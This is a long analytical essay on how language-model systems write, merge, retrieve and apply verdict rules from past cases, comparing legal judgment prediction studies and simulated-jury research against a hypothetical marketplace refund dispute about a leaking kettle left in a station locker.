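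For law articles, nearly all the gain came from the first drafts of the rules, probably because an article's label is only a number. The meaning of "theft" is clear from the word, but a model that doesn't remember what Article 234 covers can only guess. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had found the same problem in *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration*, where GPT-3.5 on its own got 49.65% of charges right but only 4.08% of articles. So a rule for an article helps partly by explaining what the number means. A similar gain is unlikely in a marketplace whose outcomes are "refund" and "no refund".

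For prison terms, leaving the rules alone worked better than repeatedly revising the latest version. Those revisions reduced accuracy to 20.81%, which is lower than with no rules at all. Zhang, Tian and colleagues attribute such drops to overfitting, meaning that the rules had adapted too closely to particular cases. The drop was smaller on the newer cases, where accuracy was 37.35% with the first drafts and 31.52% with revisions of the latest version. For charges, even this kind of revision worked better than the first drafts.

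The last row of the table shows that charge accuracy fell by half without BERT's list, so the rules can't be credited with all of the accuracy. They seem to work well for choosing among a few plausible outcomes but poorly for finding the right one from scratch.

### How VERDICT writes, merges and deletes rules

RLJP finishes revising a rule before using it, while the system in Liao and colleagues' *VERDICT* keeps changing its rules as it decides more cases.

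The method first builds an archive of precedents. If the system's final decision matches the court's, it stores the facts, reasoning and verdict there. Otherwise, the case goes into a separate buffer. This keeps faulty reasoning out of the archive but fills it with cases that the system could already decide. The cases it got wrong, where a new rule would help most, don't contribute to the first draft of the rules. The method also requires a known outcome for every case, so a marketplace could use it only for disputes that its staff have also decided.

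Once the archive has gained enough new precedents, a language model summarises a cluster of similar ones, all with the same article of law and charge, into a rough rule. In a contrast step, the model then compares pairs of cases that share an article and a charge but differ in their reasoning, and adds the feature that separates them to the rule as a condition or exception. For example, the reasoning in one case might depend on the offender's motive, and in the other on the objective danger of the act.

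This is a weaker test of the boundary between charges than RLJP's quiz, because both cases in a pair carry the same charge. Comparing them can clarify why that charge applies, but gives less information about when a neighbouring charge would apply instead.

Later checks raise or lower each rule's confidence score, and the system deletes any rule whose score falls below 0.3. From time to time, it groups rules that repeat one another and has a model summarise each group as a single rule. The new rule's confidence score is the sum of the old scores, up to a cap.

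### An assault at a barbecue stall

Liao and colleagues illustrate the rules with a case from January 2025. A man was drinking at a public barbecue stall when a stranger looked at him. The man felt provoked and hit the stranger with a beer bottle, which caused a minor injury and chaos at the stall. He said he was venting his anger and had no grudge against the victim.

The drafting model chose Article 234, on intentional injury, because of the injury. The checking model's prompt included a stored rule that an attack in a public place to vent anger falls under Article 293, on picking quarrels and provoking trouble. The checking model rejected the draft on the grounds that the disturbance of public order mattered more than the injury. The final verdict, Article 293, matched the court's. Two systems without such rules, including one that had retrieved precedents for both articles, chose intentional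 injury.

The example shows how a rule can direct a model to the facts that matter, here the place and the motive, when the most conspicuous fact suggests a different verdict. But the rule as quoted has only two conditions and no exceptions. Suppose a man loses his temper with his business partner over a private quarrel and hits him in the street. He is also venting anger in a public place, but because the quarrel is private, a court might well call that intentional injury. A quiz with a few such look-alike cases would show whether the rule needs another condition.

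On 8,199 judgments from 2025, the full system, which uses both written rules and precedents, chose the right law article in 90.56% of cases. Accuracy fell to 88.46% without the rules and to 86.55% without either. The rules therefore added about two points, or roughly 170 correct cases, a modest gain about as large as that from adding the precedents alone. They added 1.5 points for charges and only 0.6 for prison terms.

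Liao and colleagues did not run the system without the contrast step, without merging or without deletion. The two points are therefore evidence for having rules, but they don't show that this way of maintaining them is better than a simpler one.

### Comparing the reported scores

The charge accuracies reported on CAIL2018, 96.00% for RLJP and 82.40% for VERDICT, don't show that RLJP is the better system. Both papers compare their systems with PLJP, by Wu and colleagues, which gives a model short summaries of similar precedents and their outcomes but no written rules. The table shows the charge accuracy in each paper, in percent.

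| Source | Charges to choose from | BERT | PLJP | The paper's new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 42 | 89.10 | 94.99 | 94.99 (PLJP) |
| Zhang, Tian and colleagues | 42 | 89.10 | 4.99 | 96.00 (RLJP) |
| Liao and colleagues | 115 | 75.85 | 79.32 | 82.40 (VERDICT) |

The 4.99% is almost certainly a misprint for 94.99%. Several of PLJP's other scores in the paper are also missing their first digit, such as 8.72% where Wu and colleagues reported 48.72%. With the digit restored, RLJP's lead over PLJP on charges falls from 91 points to one.

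The 79.32% has a different explanation. Liao and colleagues used a version of CAIL2018 with 115 charges, which makes the task harder. BERT, a much simpler system, scored about 13 points lower on this version than on the other, and PLJP scored about 16 points lower. Most of the gap between RLJP and VERDICT could easily come from this difference in the data.

The comparison within the RLJP paper has problems too. The scores for BERT and several other competing methods match those reported by Wu and colleagues to the second decimal. Both teams split the data at random, so new runs would have been very unlikely to give identical scores. Zhang, Tian and colleagues probably copied the older scores, in which case RLJP and the competing methods may have been tested on different cases.

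RLJP's results also vary within the paper. The full system's accuracy on law articles is 88.12% in the main results but 91.27% in the ablation. Its macro F1 score, which counts rare articles as much as common ones, is 54.42% in the main results and 88.32% in the ablation. The researchers write that RLJP did best on every measure, but a rival system, D-LADAN, had an article accuracy of 91.05%, which is higher than RLJP's main result and lower than its ablation result.

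RLJP's largest reported lead is on long cases, where it got 91.67% of charges right and PLJP got 40.94%. The long-case set contains 7,499 cases, but the tenth of the data reserved for testing contains only about 8,200 cases of all lengths combined. The long-case set therefore probably includes many cases used in training.

VERDICT has a smaller discrepancy of this kind. Its macro F1 for prison terms on CAIL2018 is 34.08% in the main results but 29.08% in the ablation. The system without memory scored 30.20% in the ablation, so if the 29.08% figure is correct, memory slightly lowered the score.

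The ablations are still more informative than the comparisons between systems, because each one changes a single part of a system and keeps the rest. They suggest that testing and revising rules on look-alike cases helps, though neither paper gives a reliable estimate of how much it would help with another kind of dispute.

### Merged rules can look too certain

A marketplace that keeps adding rules will soon have several versions of the same rule. Merging them shortens the prompt, but adding up their confidence scores can give a weak rule a high score.

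Suppose three near-identical rules each have a confidence of 0.4, confidence is capped at 1, and each check that contradicts a rule lowers its confidence by 0.1. Separately, each rule would fall below 0.3 and disappear after two contradictions. If they are merged and their confidences added, the merged rule starts at the cap and disappears only after eight. That would be fair if the three rules rested on different past cases. But near-identical rules often come from the same few disputes, and adding their confidences then counts those disputes three times. It would be safer to list the supporting cases of all three rules, count each case once, and recompute the confidence.

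The checks can also inflate a rule's confidence score. If the model that checks a decision has the rule in its prompt, it may approve the decision because of the rule, and the score then rises because of a verdict the rule influenced. Only outside confirmation, such as a decision by staff who haven't seen the rule, should count.

Merging similar rules can change what they cover. "Refund a buyer who promptly sends a video, unless the seller disclosed the fault" and "Refund a buyer who promptly sends a video, unless the video shows another item" have similar wording, so a search for duplicates may group them. The merged rule should keep both exceptions, but a careless summary may drop them and leave only "Refund a buyer who promptly sends a video." A merged rule should therefore have to pass the look-alike tests of all the rules it replaces.

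### Details disappear when models rewrite their own guidance

The same loss can happen whenever a language model rewrites a stored text. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, which the researchers call context collapse. A model doing tasks in simulated apps, such as email, rewrote all its accumulated notes after each step. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the model's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model had scored without any notes. The researchers also describe brevity bias, a milder tendency for repeated optimisation to turn specific instructions into short, generic ones.

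Their remedy is to store the guidance as separate items, each with an identifier and two counters for how often it helped and how often it misled. The model proposes only small additions and corrections, and ordinary code merges these into the collection, so unedited items keep their exact wording. On average, the method scored 10.6% higher than strong alternatives on the app tasks and 8.6% higher on the financial ones, though it includes other changes besides the small edits.

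A rule store consists of separate items, so one bad rewrite is unlikely to wipe out all of it. Slower damage is probably the greater danger, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found it in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 puzzles, each with a pattern in coloured grids to work out, that it could solve without notes. The model wrote general lessons from the correct solutions and updated them after every puzzle. After ten rounds, with these lessons in its prompt, it solved only 10 of the 19.

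When the model instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions together, it still solved all 19 after 50 rounds of updates. So the number of rewrites alone can't explain the damage. The researchers suggest that errors build up because early mistakes in the lessons become the basis for later versions.

They also tested newer models as coding agents that could inspect, revise and delete their own notes. The table shows percent accuracy on similar puzzles.

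| Model | No notes | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models improved at first and then got worse. Claude Sonnet 5 still ended up better than it had been without notes, while GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended up worse. A marketplace that tried out such a system for a few weeks might see only the improvement.

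Zhang, Lin and colleagues trace the decline to several faults in how the models generalise. The models group experiences that don't belong together, fit their lessons too closely to a narrow run of examples, and drop the conditions under which a lesson applies. The last fault is the most worrying for verdict rules, because conditions and exceptions decide the close cases. The experiments used puzzles, shopping tasks and simulated apps, not disputes, so the size of the effect may be quite different for refunds. Still, there is no obvious reason why models would keep the exceptions in refund rules.

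Separate items only partly solve the problem. In the same study, the method from *Agentic Context Engineering* raised one model's success on the app tasks from 66% to 76% when given correct solutions, while full records of past attempts raised it to 73%. For a smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, the method lowered success from 14% to 10%, while the full records raised it to 23%.

The safest practice is to keep the past cases behind every rule and base each revision on them rather than on the previous wording. The marketplace should also change a rule only when new cases give a reason to. In a further puzzle experiment, models that could either keep raw cases or summarise them mostly kept them, and were about twice as accurate as models that had to summarise every time.

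### Rules that outlive the policy

Suppose the marketplace extends its time limit for videos from 24 to 48 hours on 1 March. Hundreds of past cases support the old rule, and its confidence is at the cap. With the numbers used above, the system would need eight contradictions before deleting the rule, and each could mean a buyer wrongly lost a refund. A rule that rarely comes up might stay in the rule store for years because so few cases test it.

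The look-alike test would make matters worse. It includes buyers who were refused because they sent a video after 30 hours, which was the correct verdict in February. A new rule with the 48-hour limit is marked wrong on all of these cases and scores lower than the outdated rule, so a system that always builds on the best-scoring version would return to the old limit.

VERDICT's test on 2025 judgments can't show how well the system handles such a change. Liao and colleagues kept only the articles and charges that also occur in the older data, which excludes any newly created offence. The system does link each rule to the statute it interprets, which would help. A marketplace could likewise link its rules to policy clauses and suspend all the rules under a clause on the day that clause changes. It would also need to date its past cases, so that it can remove the outdated ones from the tests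 or have staff decide them again under the new policy. Until there are enough new decisions, a person has to write the replacement rule from the policy.

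## Finding the rules for a new case and applying them

The locker dispute that the marketplace receives involves a leaking kettle, a courier, a locker at a railway station and a video sent after 30 hours. Suppose the rule store contains the right rule, "Count the time limit from when the buyer could first collect the parcel." Because this rule doesn't mention a kettle, station or video, a search for similar wording may rank it below a rule about lockers that damage parcels.

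Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Rule Retrieval and Reasoning with Self-Induction and Relevance ReEstimate*, attribute the difficulty of retrieving rules to the gap between specific questions and abstract rules. A factual question usually shares words with the passage that answers it, but a rule uses general terms, so "California" in a question may correspond to "Region Z" in the rule. A rule also states a conclusion, which a new case doesn't have yet.

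A system can try to bridge the gap in several ways:

- Search for similar past cases and take the rules attached to them. This compares facts with facts, but it can miss a rule whose supporting cases look different on the surface.
- Compare the case with the rules directly. This is the simplest method and suffers most from the gap.
- Filter by legal category first, such as the article of law or the policy clause, and search only within it.
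- Have a model draft the rule it would expect to apply, and search for stored rules that resemble the draft.

Filtering keeps out rules on unrelated subjects, but an early mistake can permanently exclude the right rule. *Co-adaptive Rule Routing and Constraining for Structured Knowledge Retrieval* (2026) gives an example from academic paper search. GPT-5 interpreted a query correctly and added a sensible filter for the field of study, but the search tool applied the filter badly and missed the right paper, which a broader search found. In 190 queries, GPT-5 chose the narrower search even though the broader one was better. A marketplace that looks only under "late complaints" could similarly miss a locker rule that staff filed under "delivery".

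### Searching with a drafted rule

In the drafting method, which Huang and colleagues call self-induction, a model reads the new case and writes a general rule that might help decide it. The system searches with this draft, alone or together with the case. Optionally, a model then reranks the top results by whether each rule can apply to the facts and would help decide the case.

They tried this with embeddings and with BM25, an older method that matches keywords. BM25 gives a document *d* a score for each word *w* in the query and adds the scores up:

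BM25 = Σ IDF(*w*) · *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *b* · |*d*| / *L*))

Here *f* is how often the word occurs in the document, |*d*| is the document's length and *L* is the average length. IDF is larger for rarer words, so "locker" counts for more than "parcel". The constants *k* and *b* are often set to about 1.2 and 0.75. With these values, a word that occurs ten times in a document of average length counts only about twice as much as one that occurs once.

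The table shows the percentage of Chinese criminal cases from CAIL2018 for which the right rule came first. Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, wrote the drafts.

| Search text | BM25 | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| The case itself | 25.30 | 9.04 |
| The drafted rule | 78.91 | 76.51 |
| The drafted rule, with results ranked again | 86.75 | 81.32 |

The effect on the final answers was smaller. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers for the same model and a smaller model. These searches used BM25, and those with a draft also included the case.

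| What the model had | 72B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80.12 | 61.45 |
| Rules found with the case alone | 73.49 | 36.75 |
| Only its own drafted rule | 84.94 | 64.46 |
| Rules found with the draft | 86.14 | 59.64 |
| The same, ranked again | 86.75 | 73.49 |
| The right rule, supplied by the researchers | 98.90 | 96.39 |

Poor retrieval gave worse results than no retrieval, especially for the small model. The large model did nearly as well with its own draft as with the stored rules. The percentages suggest a test of about 166 cases, of which the large model got only three more right with the best retrieval than with its draft alone.

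That probably reflects how much criminal law the model had learned in training. It can't have learned a marketplace's unwritten habits, so its draft for the locker dispute may well contain the wrong time limit. Searching with the draft could still find the right rule, since both would mention deadlines and collection. The system should use the draft only to search, then discard it so that the model doesn't decide the case by a rule it has just made up.

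The CAIL2018 store held only 166 rules. In a test on another dataset, retrieval got worse when Huang and colleagues doubled the store by adding irrelevant rules. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a test with 4.94 million rules in *Beyond Factual Knowledge* and found that current models struggle with large rule sets. The rules are deliberately odd, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows. Under one rule, happy people go to the forest, and under another, anyone who enters a forest catches fire. A question about a happy person may need both rules, but a search for "happy" finds only the first.

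Disputes can have the same structure. Under one rule, a video of a different item may not count as a video, and another rule may cover disputes without a video. The second rule becomes relevant only after the model applies the first, so the system has to search again then. Yu and colleagues trained a model to do this internally, choosing new rules at each step of its reasoning. With 10,000 rules, it ranked the right one first more than 85% of the time, over 60 points better than the strongest alternative. Their method required training on a large collection of rules, but a marketplace could run an ordinary search after each step instead.

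### How VERDICT ranks stored rules

The system that Liao and colleagues built, whose rules grow and disappear as it decides cases, combines several of these methods. It first selects candidate statutes for the new case. It then gives each stored precedent or rule *m* a score:

Score(*m*) = 0.4 · overlap + 0.3 · links + 0.3 · similarity

The overlap is the number of statutes and charges that the stored item and the new case share, divided by the number that appear in either. The similarity is the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

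The links come from a graph that connects past cases with the same article and charge. The system finds the past cases closest in text to the new one and follows their links to further cases. It then counts how many of these cases are associated with the stored item. This can retrieve a rule whose wording is quite unlike that of the new case.

The marketplace can use policy clauses in place of statutes. Suppose the locker dispute falls under clause 2 on deadlines and clause 5 on parcels held for collection. The system reaches ten past cases through the graph, and the table shows each count divided by ten, giving a value between 0 and 1.

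| Stored rule | Clauses | Overlap | Links | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the time limit from when the buyer could collect | 2, 5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Refund if a video arrives within 24 hours | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.62 |
| The courier pays if a locker damages the parcel | 7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.30 |

The first score is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.73. Text similarity alone would have put the courier rule at the top.

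Without the division by ten, the links would outweigh the rest of the score. Liao and colleagues define the links as a plain count, so a count of 6 would add 1.8, while the other two parts together can add at most 0.7. With plain counts, the 24-hour rule scores 2.78 and the collection rule 2.35, which reverses their order. VERDICT passes on only the top three precedents and the top three rules, so in a large store, using plain counts could easily push the right rule out. Anyone who copies the formula should scale the count first.

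The overlap also depends on the candidate statutes. If the system had missed clause 5, the collection rule's overlap would have dropped from 1.0 to 0.5 and its score to 0.53, below the 24-hour rule's score. This is still better than a strict filter, which would have removed the rule from the ranking. Liao and colleagues set the weights by experiment but published no results with one of the three parts removed, so it's unclear whether the graph helps enough to justify the extra work.

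### An agent that rewrites searches

Finding similar past cases is hard too. In *When Rules Learn*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared BM25 with three embedding models on searches through 55,192 Chinese legal documents. They measured the share of the relevant cases that appeared in the top 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 results and averaged the five figures. BM25 scored 58.69%, and the best embedding model, which was trained on legal data, scored 57.07%. That model found more of the relevant cases in the top 1,000 but far fewer in the top 50, which matters more for a system that shows a judge only a few cases.

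The researchers therefore kept BM25 and had a small model rewrite each query before the search. The rules in this study are instructions for rewriting queries, not for deciding who should win. One rule is to add synonyms and related terms for each key legal concept. For the locker dispute, the model might add "pickup point" and "late complaint".

An agent developed these rewriting rules in a paper from June 2026. It starts with one rule written by a person and takes up to 500 steps. At each step it does one of three things:

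- It writes a new rule or edits an old one.
- It tests a combination of rules on 100 practice queries.
- It considers removing a rule. The model answers seven times whether any rule should go and, if most answers are yes, seven times which one. The rule goes only if most of those answers agree.

The best combination then gets a final test on 700 other queries. The main competing method is much simpler: a model writes a batch of rules, and the researchers test each one separately on the practice queries and combine the best three. The table compares the average scores in percent.

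| Model that wrote the rules | Best three rules | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.95 | 60.29 |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.57 | 60.70 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 61.20 | 61.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.94 | 61.55 |

Three rules written by people scored 60.52%. The best agent scored one point higher than those rules and nearly three points higher than the original queries. The agent did better than the simple method on average, but the three smaller models did slightly worse with the agent in the top 50 and top 100. Only gpt-oss-120b improved at every length.

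Despite the paper's title, the agents didn't learn to write better rules. Rules from the last hundred steps were no better than those from the first hundred, and the best agent improved mainly by building on combinations that had already worked. The agents were also poor at deleting rules. Tao and colleagues asked for about six active rules, but Qwen3-4B kept 38 on average. The largest model kept about six but deleted some of its best ones. A marketplace could get most of the benefit by using the simple method and testing on a hundred old searches.

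### From 17 jurors' reasons to a guideline

In *CyberJurors*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied disputes much like the marketplace's. An online platform for second-hand goods asks 17 volunteer jurors to vote on each dispute and give reasons, and the majority decides. Finding enough volunteers typically takes days, so the researchers built a system to simulate the jury.

The researchers first collected 6,000 disputes from 2025 in a dataset called VerdictBench. Each dispute contains the chat between buyer and seller, their evidence and the jurors' votes, with an average of 14 images and about one video. Sellers won 62.6% of the disputes. The researchers used 3,009 disputes for writing guidelines, 986 for validation and 2,005 for the final test.

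To write a guideline, a language model reads one past dispute, the 17 jurors' reasons and the verdict. It then writes two to four rules, which must be general enough to reuse in other disputes. A sample rule in its instructions is that a "no returns" clause generally has no force if the seller hid a serious defect.

The jurors' reasons, like the judges' explanations in the Chinese judgments, show the model which facts mattered. But each guideline comes from a single dispute, and Sun and colleagues don't describe testing it on similar cases before adding it to the store.

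Before the model writes a new guideline, the system retrieves guidelines from similar disputes and adds them to the prompt, to make the results more consistent. This can limit contradictions among the stored rules, but it also makes the rules depend on the order of the disputes. If an early dispute produces the rule that buyers of used goods must accept wear, the model may treat the yellowing of a hat in a later dispute as wear. Had the hat dispute come first, the model might have written a rule that sellers must mention discolouration.

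### From guidelines to a verdict

A new dispute goes through these steps:

1. The system finds the most similar past disputes by cosine similarity and takes their guidelines.
2. Each of 17 simulated jurors has a persona, with details such as age, gender, occupation, character and interests. The juror receives the three retrieved rules whose text is closest to this persona.
3. The juror works out what the parties disagree about, then picks the most promising piece of evidence from one side and examines it. It does this up to three times for each side, compares the findings and votes.
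4. The jurors see a summary of everyone's reasons, as well as the verdicts of the jurors they "follow" in a simulated social network, and vote again. They stop when more than 80% agree, or after three rounds.
5. The side with more votes wins.

One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, plays all 17 jurors. Sun and colleagues added the parts one at a time and tested each version on the 986 validation disputes. Each row in the table includes all the parts from the rows above it.

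| Part added | Accuracy (%) | Error in vote counts (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54.16 | – |
| General rule prompt | 58.76 | – |
| Structured reasoning | 64.06 | – |
| Evidence search | 67.34 | – |
| Jury discussion | 70.18 | 6.21 |
| Precedent guidelines | 72.52 | 6.32 |

Sellers won 619 of these disputes, so a program that always chose the seller would score 62.8%. The baseline and the version with general rules both scored lower. The full system does more than favour sellers. Its macro F1, which gives equal weight to buyers' and sellers' wins, was 0.70, compared with about 0.39 for always choosing the seller.

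But the base rate makes the 4.6 points from the general rule prompt harder to interpret. Most of its rules limit refunds, for example by requiring conclusive evidence from the buyer or treating ordinary wear on used goods as normal. Language models tend to favour buyers in these disputes. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on disputes decided by a single vote differed by 66.5 points depending on which side had won. A prompt that made the model stricter with buyers would therefore raise its accuracy, even if the model didn't understand the individual disputes any better.

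The precedent guidelines added 2.34 points, or about 23 disputes. Sun and colleagues found this gain statistically significant across five runs, but each run of the stability test used the same 100 disputes. The test shows that the gain isn't an accident of one run, but it is weaker evidence of how large the gain would be on other disputes. The guidelines may also have made the jurors stricter with buyers, but the ablation doesn't give separate accuracies for disputes that buyers won and disputes that sellers won.

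The match to the human vote counts got slightly worse with the guidelines. RMSE, the root mean square error, measures the typical gap between the simulated and real votes for a side, with extra weight on large gaps:

RMSE = √(mean of (simulated votes − real votes)²)

If the simulated jury gives the seller 16 votes and the real jury gave 10, the error for that dispute is 6, even though both juries chose the same winner. The simulated votes were often lopsided, which is unsurprising when one model plays every juror. Shared guidelines may also have made the jurors vote slightly more alike.

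In the final test, the system scored 72.92% and the best competing court simulator scored 66.73%. For comparison, the 14 real jurors who supplied the disputes had agreed with the final verdict about 80% of the time.

On 100 disputes, a jury of 17 used about 50 million tokens, while one juror with structured reasoning and evidence search used under 3 million and scored 67.34%. Sun and colleagues did not test one juror with the precedent guidelines. A marketplace would most want to know about that version, because it might keep much of the gain with a small fraction of the tokens.

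### Different rules for different jurors

Choosing rules by persona makes sense if the aim is to imitate a jury. Jurors bring different experience to a dispute. A retired shopkeeper, for example, may think first of the seller's duty to describe the goods. But people usually write verdict rules to hold everyone to one standard, and personas can work against that.

Suppose the system retrieves eight rules for the locker dispute, and under one of them the time limit starts when the buyer can collect the parcel. If this rule is among the closest three for only five personas, the other twelve jurors vote without it. The jury may then refuse the refund by a large majority, even though the rule store contained the rule that would have granted it. The other jurors might learn of the rule during the discussion, but only if someone mentions it in a vote or a summary.

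A fixed panel would at least treat similar disputes similarly, because the same personas would tend to receive the same rules. If the panel changed between disputes, two buyers in the same position could get different verdicts because their simulated jurors had different hobbies. Selecting rules by a juror's age or gender would also be hard to defend to the losing side.

A marketplace could avoid most of this by giving every juror all the rules that apply and letting the personas differ only in how they judge the evidence. Jurors could still disagree about whether a video shows a leak, but they would all use the same time limit. Sun and colleagues did not compare the two arrangements, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

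### When retrieved rules conflict

Some apparent conflicts between rules are exceptions. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refund policy with three rules: buyers can return items within seven days, opened items are not refundable, and defective items are refundable even if opened. A buyer who opens a kettle and finds that it leaks should get a refund. If the search finds only the first two rules, the model will probably refuse the refund. Storing each rule with its exceptions prevents this.

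Even then, the model has to work out how the rules interact. The same researchers tested 11 models on 96 scenarios, each built around five rules, some of which were exceptions to others or took priority over them. The best score was about 54% of the available marks when the rules came from one source and about 50% when they came from several. The models often missed relevant rules, misapplied the ones they found or failed to follow how one rule depended on another.

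When rules really do conflict, a fixed order of authority helps. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) includes a prompt for models that check whether an AI's answer breaks any rules. Each rule has one of five levels of authority, and a rule doesn't apply if it conflicts with a higher one. At the same level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one. The model can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure".

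When rules conflict, a marketplace could give priority to the law, then its written policy, then verdict rules that a manager has approved, and finally rules that nobody has reviewed. The published CyberJurors prompt has no such order, so it leaves open which rule a simulated juror should follow if a precedent guideline contradicts a general rule. This order can't settle every conflict, because most verdict rules come from the same staff and have the same rank. When two of these conflict, the more specific one should usually take priority, since it probably records an exception. If neither is more specific, a person should decide.

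It's better to find conflicts between rules before a buyer's refund depends on them, but reading the rules isn't a reliable way to do so. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) tested this with rules for writing computer code. Two models saw a store of rules and a new rule, and had to name any existing rules that conflicted with the new one. One existing rule did conflict, but neither model named it in any of five attempts. The two rules had no words in common. Rerunning the program on a recorded input exposed the problem at once, because the program now produced an error instead of returning 29.75 as it had before.

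The marketplace can do something similar with its past cases. When it adds a rule, it can apply the new rule and each related old one separately to the same disputes, and flag every dispute where they give different outcomes. For example, "Every video must show the serial number" and "Never ask for more evidence after a prompt complaint" conflict when a prompt complaint includes a video that leaves out the number, though the rules don't look contradictory on their own.

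Allowing the model to abstain helps only partly. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) gave models contradictory specifications and an explicit option to abstain from choosing between them. The models sometimes abstained, but their tendency to do so was not a stable trait of each model. So a marketplace shouldn't rely on the model to detect every conflict and abstain. If two retrieved rules lead to different outcomes and neither has priority, ordinary code can send the dispute to a person.

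### When no rule fits

A search that returns the top three rules will return three even if none of them applies. In the self-induction experiment, the small model's accuracy fell from 61.45% to 36.75% when it received badly chosen rules. The system needs a way to return no rules, such as a minimum score or a separate check of each rule's conditions against the facts.

How readily the model should follow a retrieved rule depends on how often retrieval is right. Suppose a model decides 70% of disputes correctly on its own, 95% with the right rule and 20% with a wrong one. If a share *p* of the retrieved rules is right, always following them gives an accuracy of

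0.95*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) = 0.20 + 0.75*p*

This exceeds 70% only if *p* is above two-thirds. The model should follow the rules if *p* is 90%, but would do better without them if *p* is 50%.

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that when models answer questions from retrieved text, any fixed policy, such as always trusting the text or always trusting the model's memory, does badly in some settings. They also show that the size of the disagreement between the text and the model's memory doesn't indicate which is right. A system needs an estimate of how reliable its retrieval is, and a marketplace can get one by having staff check a sample of retrieved rules.

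In their experiments, the advantage of weighing the two sources disappeared when the model itself lacked the relevant knowledge. This applies to a marketplace's own conventions, because the model's memory contains little about them. If no stored rule fits the locker dispute and the written policy doesn't settle it, the model has no good basis for a decision and should pass the dispute to a person.

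The simulated jury's votes could help the marketplace choose further disputes for review. When CyberJurors voted unanimously for the seller, it was right 87.9% of the time, about 20 percentage points more often than when it chose the seller by 14 votes to 3. The marketplace could let the system decide disputes with unanimous votes and send the rest to staff. But unanimous jurors may all have received the same unsuitable rule, so staff should check some of those verdicts too.

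## Guidance from whole cases compared with written rules

The simulated jurors in CyberJurors are given guidelines drawn from past disputes but not the records of those disputes. Sun and colleagues keep the records in the same store as the guidelines, so they could have included them.

Seeing the whole case helps when a new dispute differs from the old ones in a way nobody foresaw. Suppose the file for case 1, the marketplace's first refund, contains a clerk's note that the courier accepts damage claims only within a day of handing over a parcel. The note explains the 24-hour limit and suggests that the locker buyer's time should run from collection. A model that reads the file therefore has a reason to treat the locker dispute differently from an ordinary late complaint.

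Written rules are shorter than whole cases. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) had GPT-4.1 condense 100 or 150 worked examples for each of eight kinds of reasoning puzzle into a short "cheat sheet". Replacing the examples with the cheat sheet cut the average prompt from 42,461 tokens to 2,036, while accuracy fell only from 91.0% to 90.0%.

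The sheet was also easier to correct than a prompt with 150 examples, which would have had no single passage to fix. In one puzzle, the model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, or answer "ambiguous". It relied too much on common sense, for instance by assuming that "their office" meant the director's. The researchers deleted the passage in the sheet that encouraged this and added an instruction against relying on such assumptions. Accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%.

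Written rules can also apply to a wider range of cases than whole past cases can. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes coding agents (models that write and run programs) using memories from one kind of task on another. Agents given raw records copied commands that didn't work in the new setting, while general insights transferred better. Similarly, a model that reads a past dispute about a leaking kettle might expect running water in a video of a broken lamp.

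### Case Law Grounding

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether past cases guide decisions better than written guidelines do. Their method has three steps:

1. Retrieve. The system finds the 15 past cases whose embeddings are closest to the new case.
2. Select. A person or a language model marks each one as a precedent or as not applying. A past case doesn't apply if it differs in a way that undercuts the argument for its outcome.
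3. Decide. The most common outcome among the marked precedents becomes the decision. In a tie, the outcome of the closest precedent wins.

In the comparison condition, people and the model received a list of written rules and decided directly.

One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, and the right answer was what the community's moderators had done. Chen and Zhang recruited 35 people who frequented these communities. The other task was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. It had 60 participants, split into those who had seen toxic content but never been its target and those who had also been a target. The right answer was the average rating from earlier raters in the same group, rounded to a whole number.

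The language model was gpt-4-turbo-preview, which is now several generations old. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with cases than with guidelines.

| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Seen toxic content, never a target | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Seen toxic content, been a target | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| r/Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
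| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 | +10.6 |

The gains were statistically significant in every group except r/AmItheAsshole, where users describe personal conflicts and ask who was in the wrong. Chen and Zhang suspect that group was an exception because its moderators are lenient. Precedents have less to clarify if moderators keep most doubtful comments anyway.

These large effects come from small samples. People judged comments in batches of ten, and r/Coronavirus had only one batch, r/Games two and r/AmItheAsshole three. If each batch had the planned three people, the 23.3-point effect for r/Coronavirus amounts to seven judgements out of thirty. The effect has the same direction in all ten comparisons, which is more convincing than its size in any one.

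### How many cases to retrieve

Chen and Zhang also estimated the accuracy with 1, 3, 5 or 10 retrieved cases. They reused the selections from the 15 cases and ignored any precedent outside the smaller set, instead of repeating the experiment.

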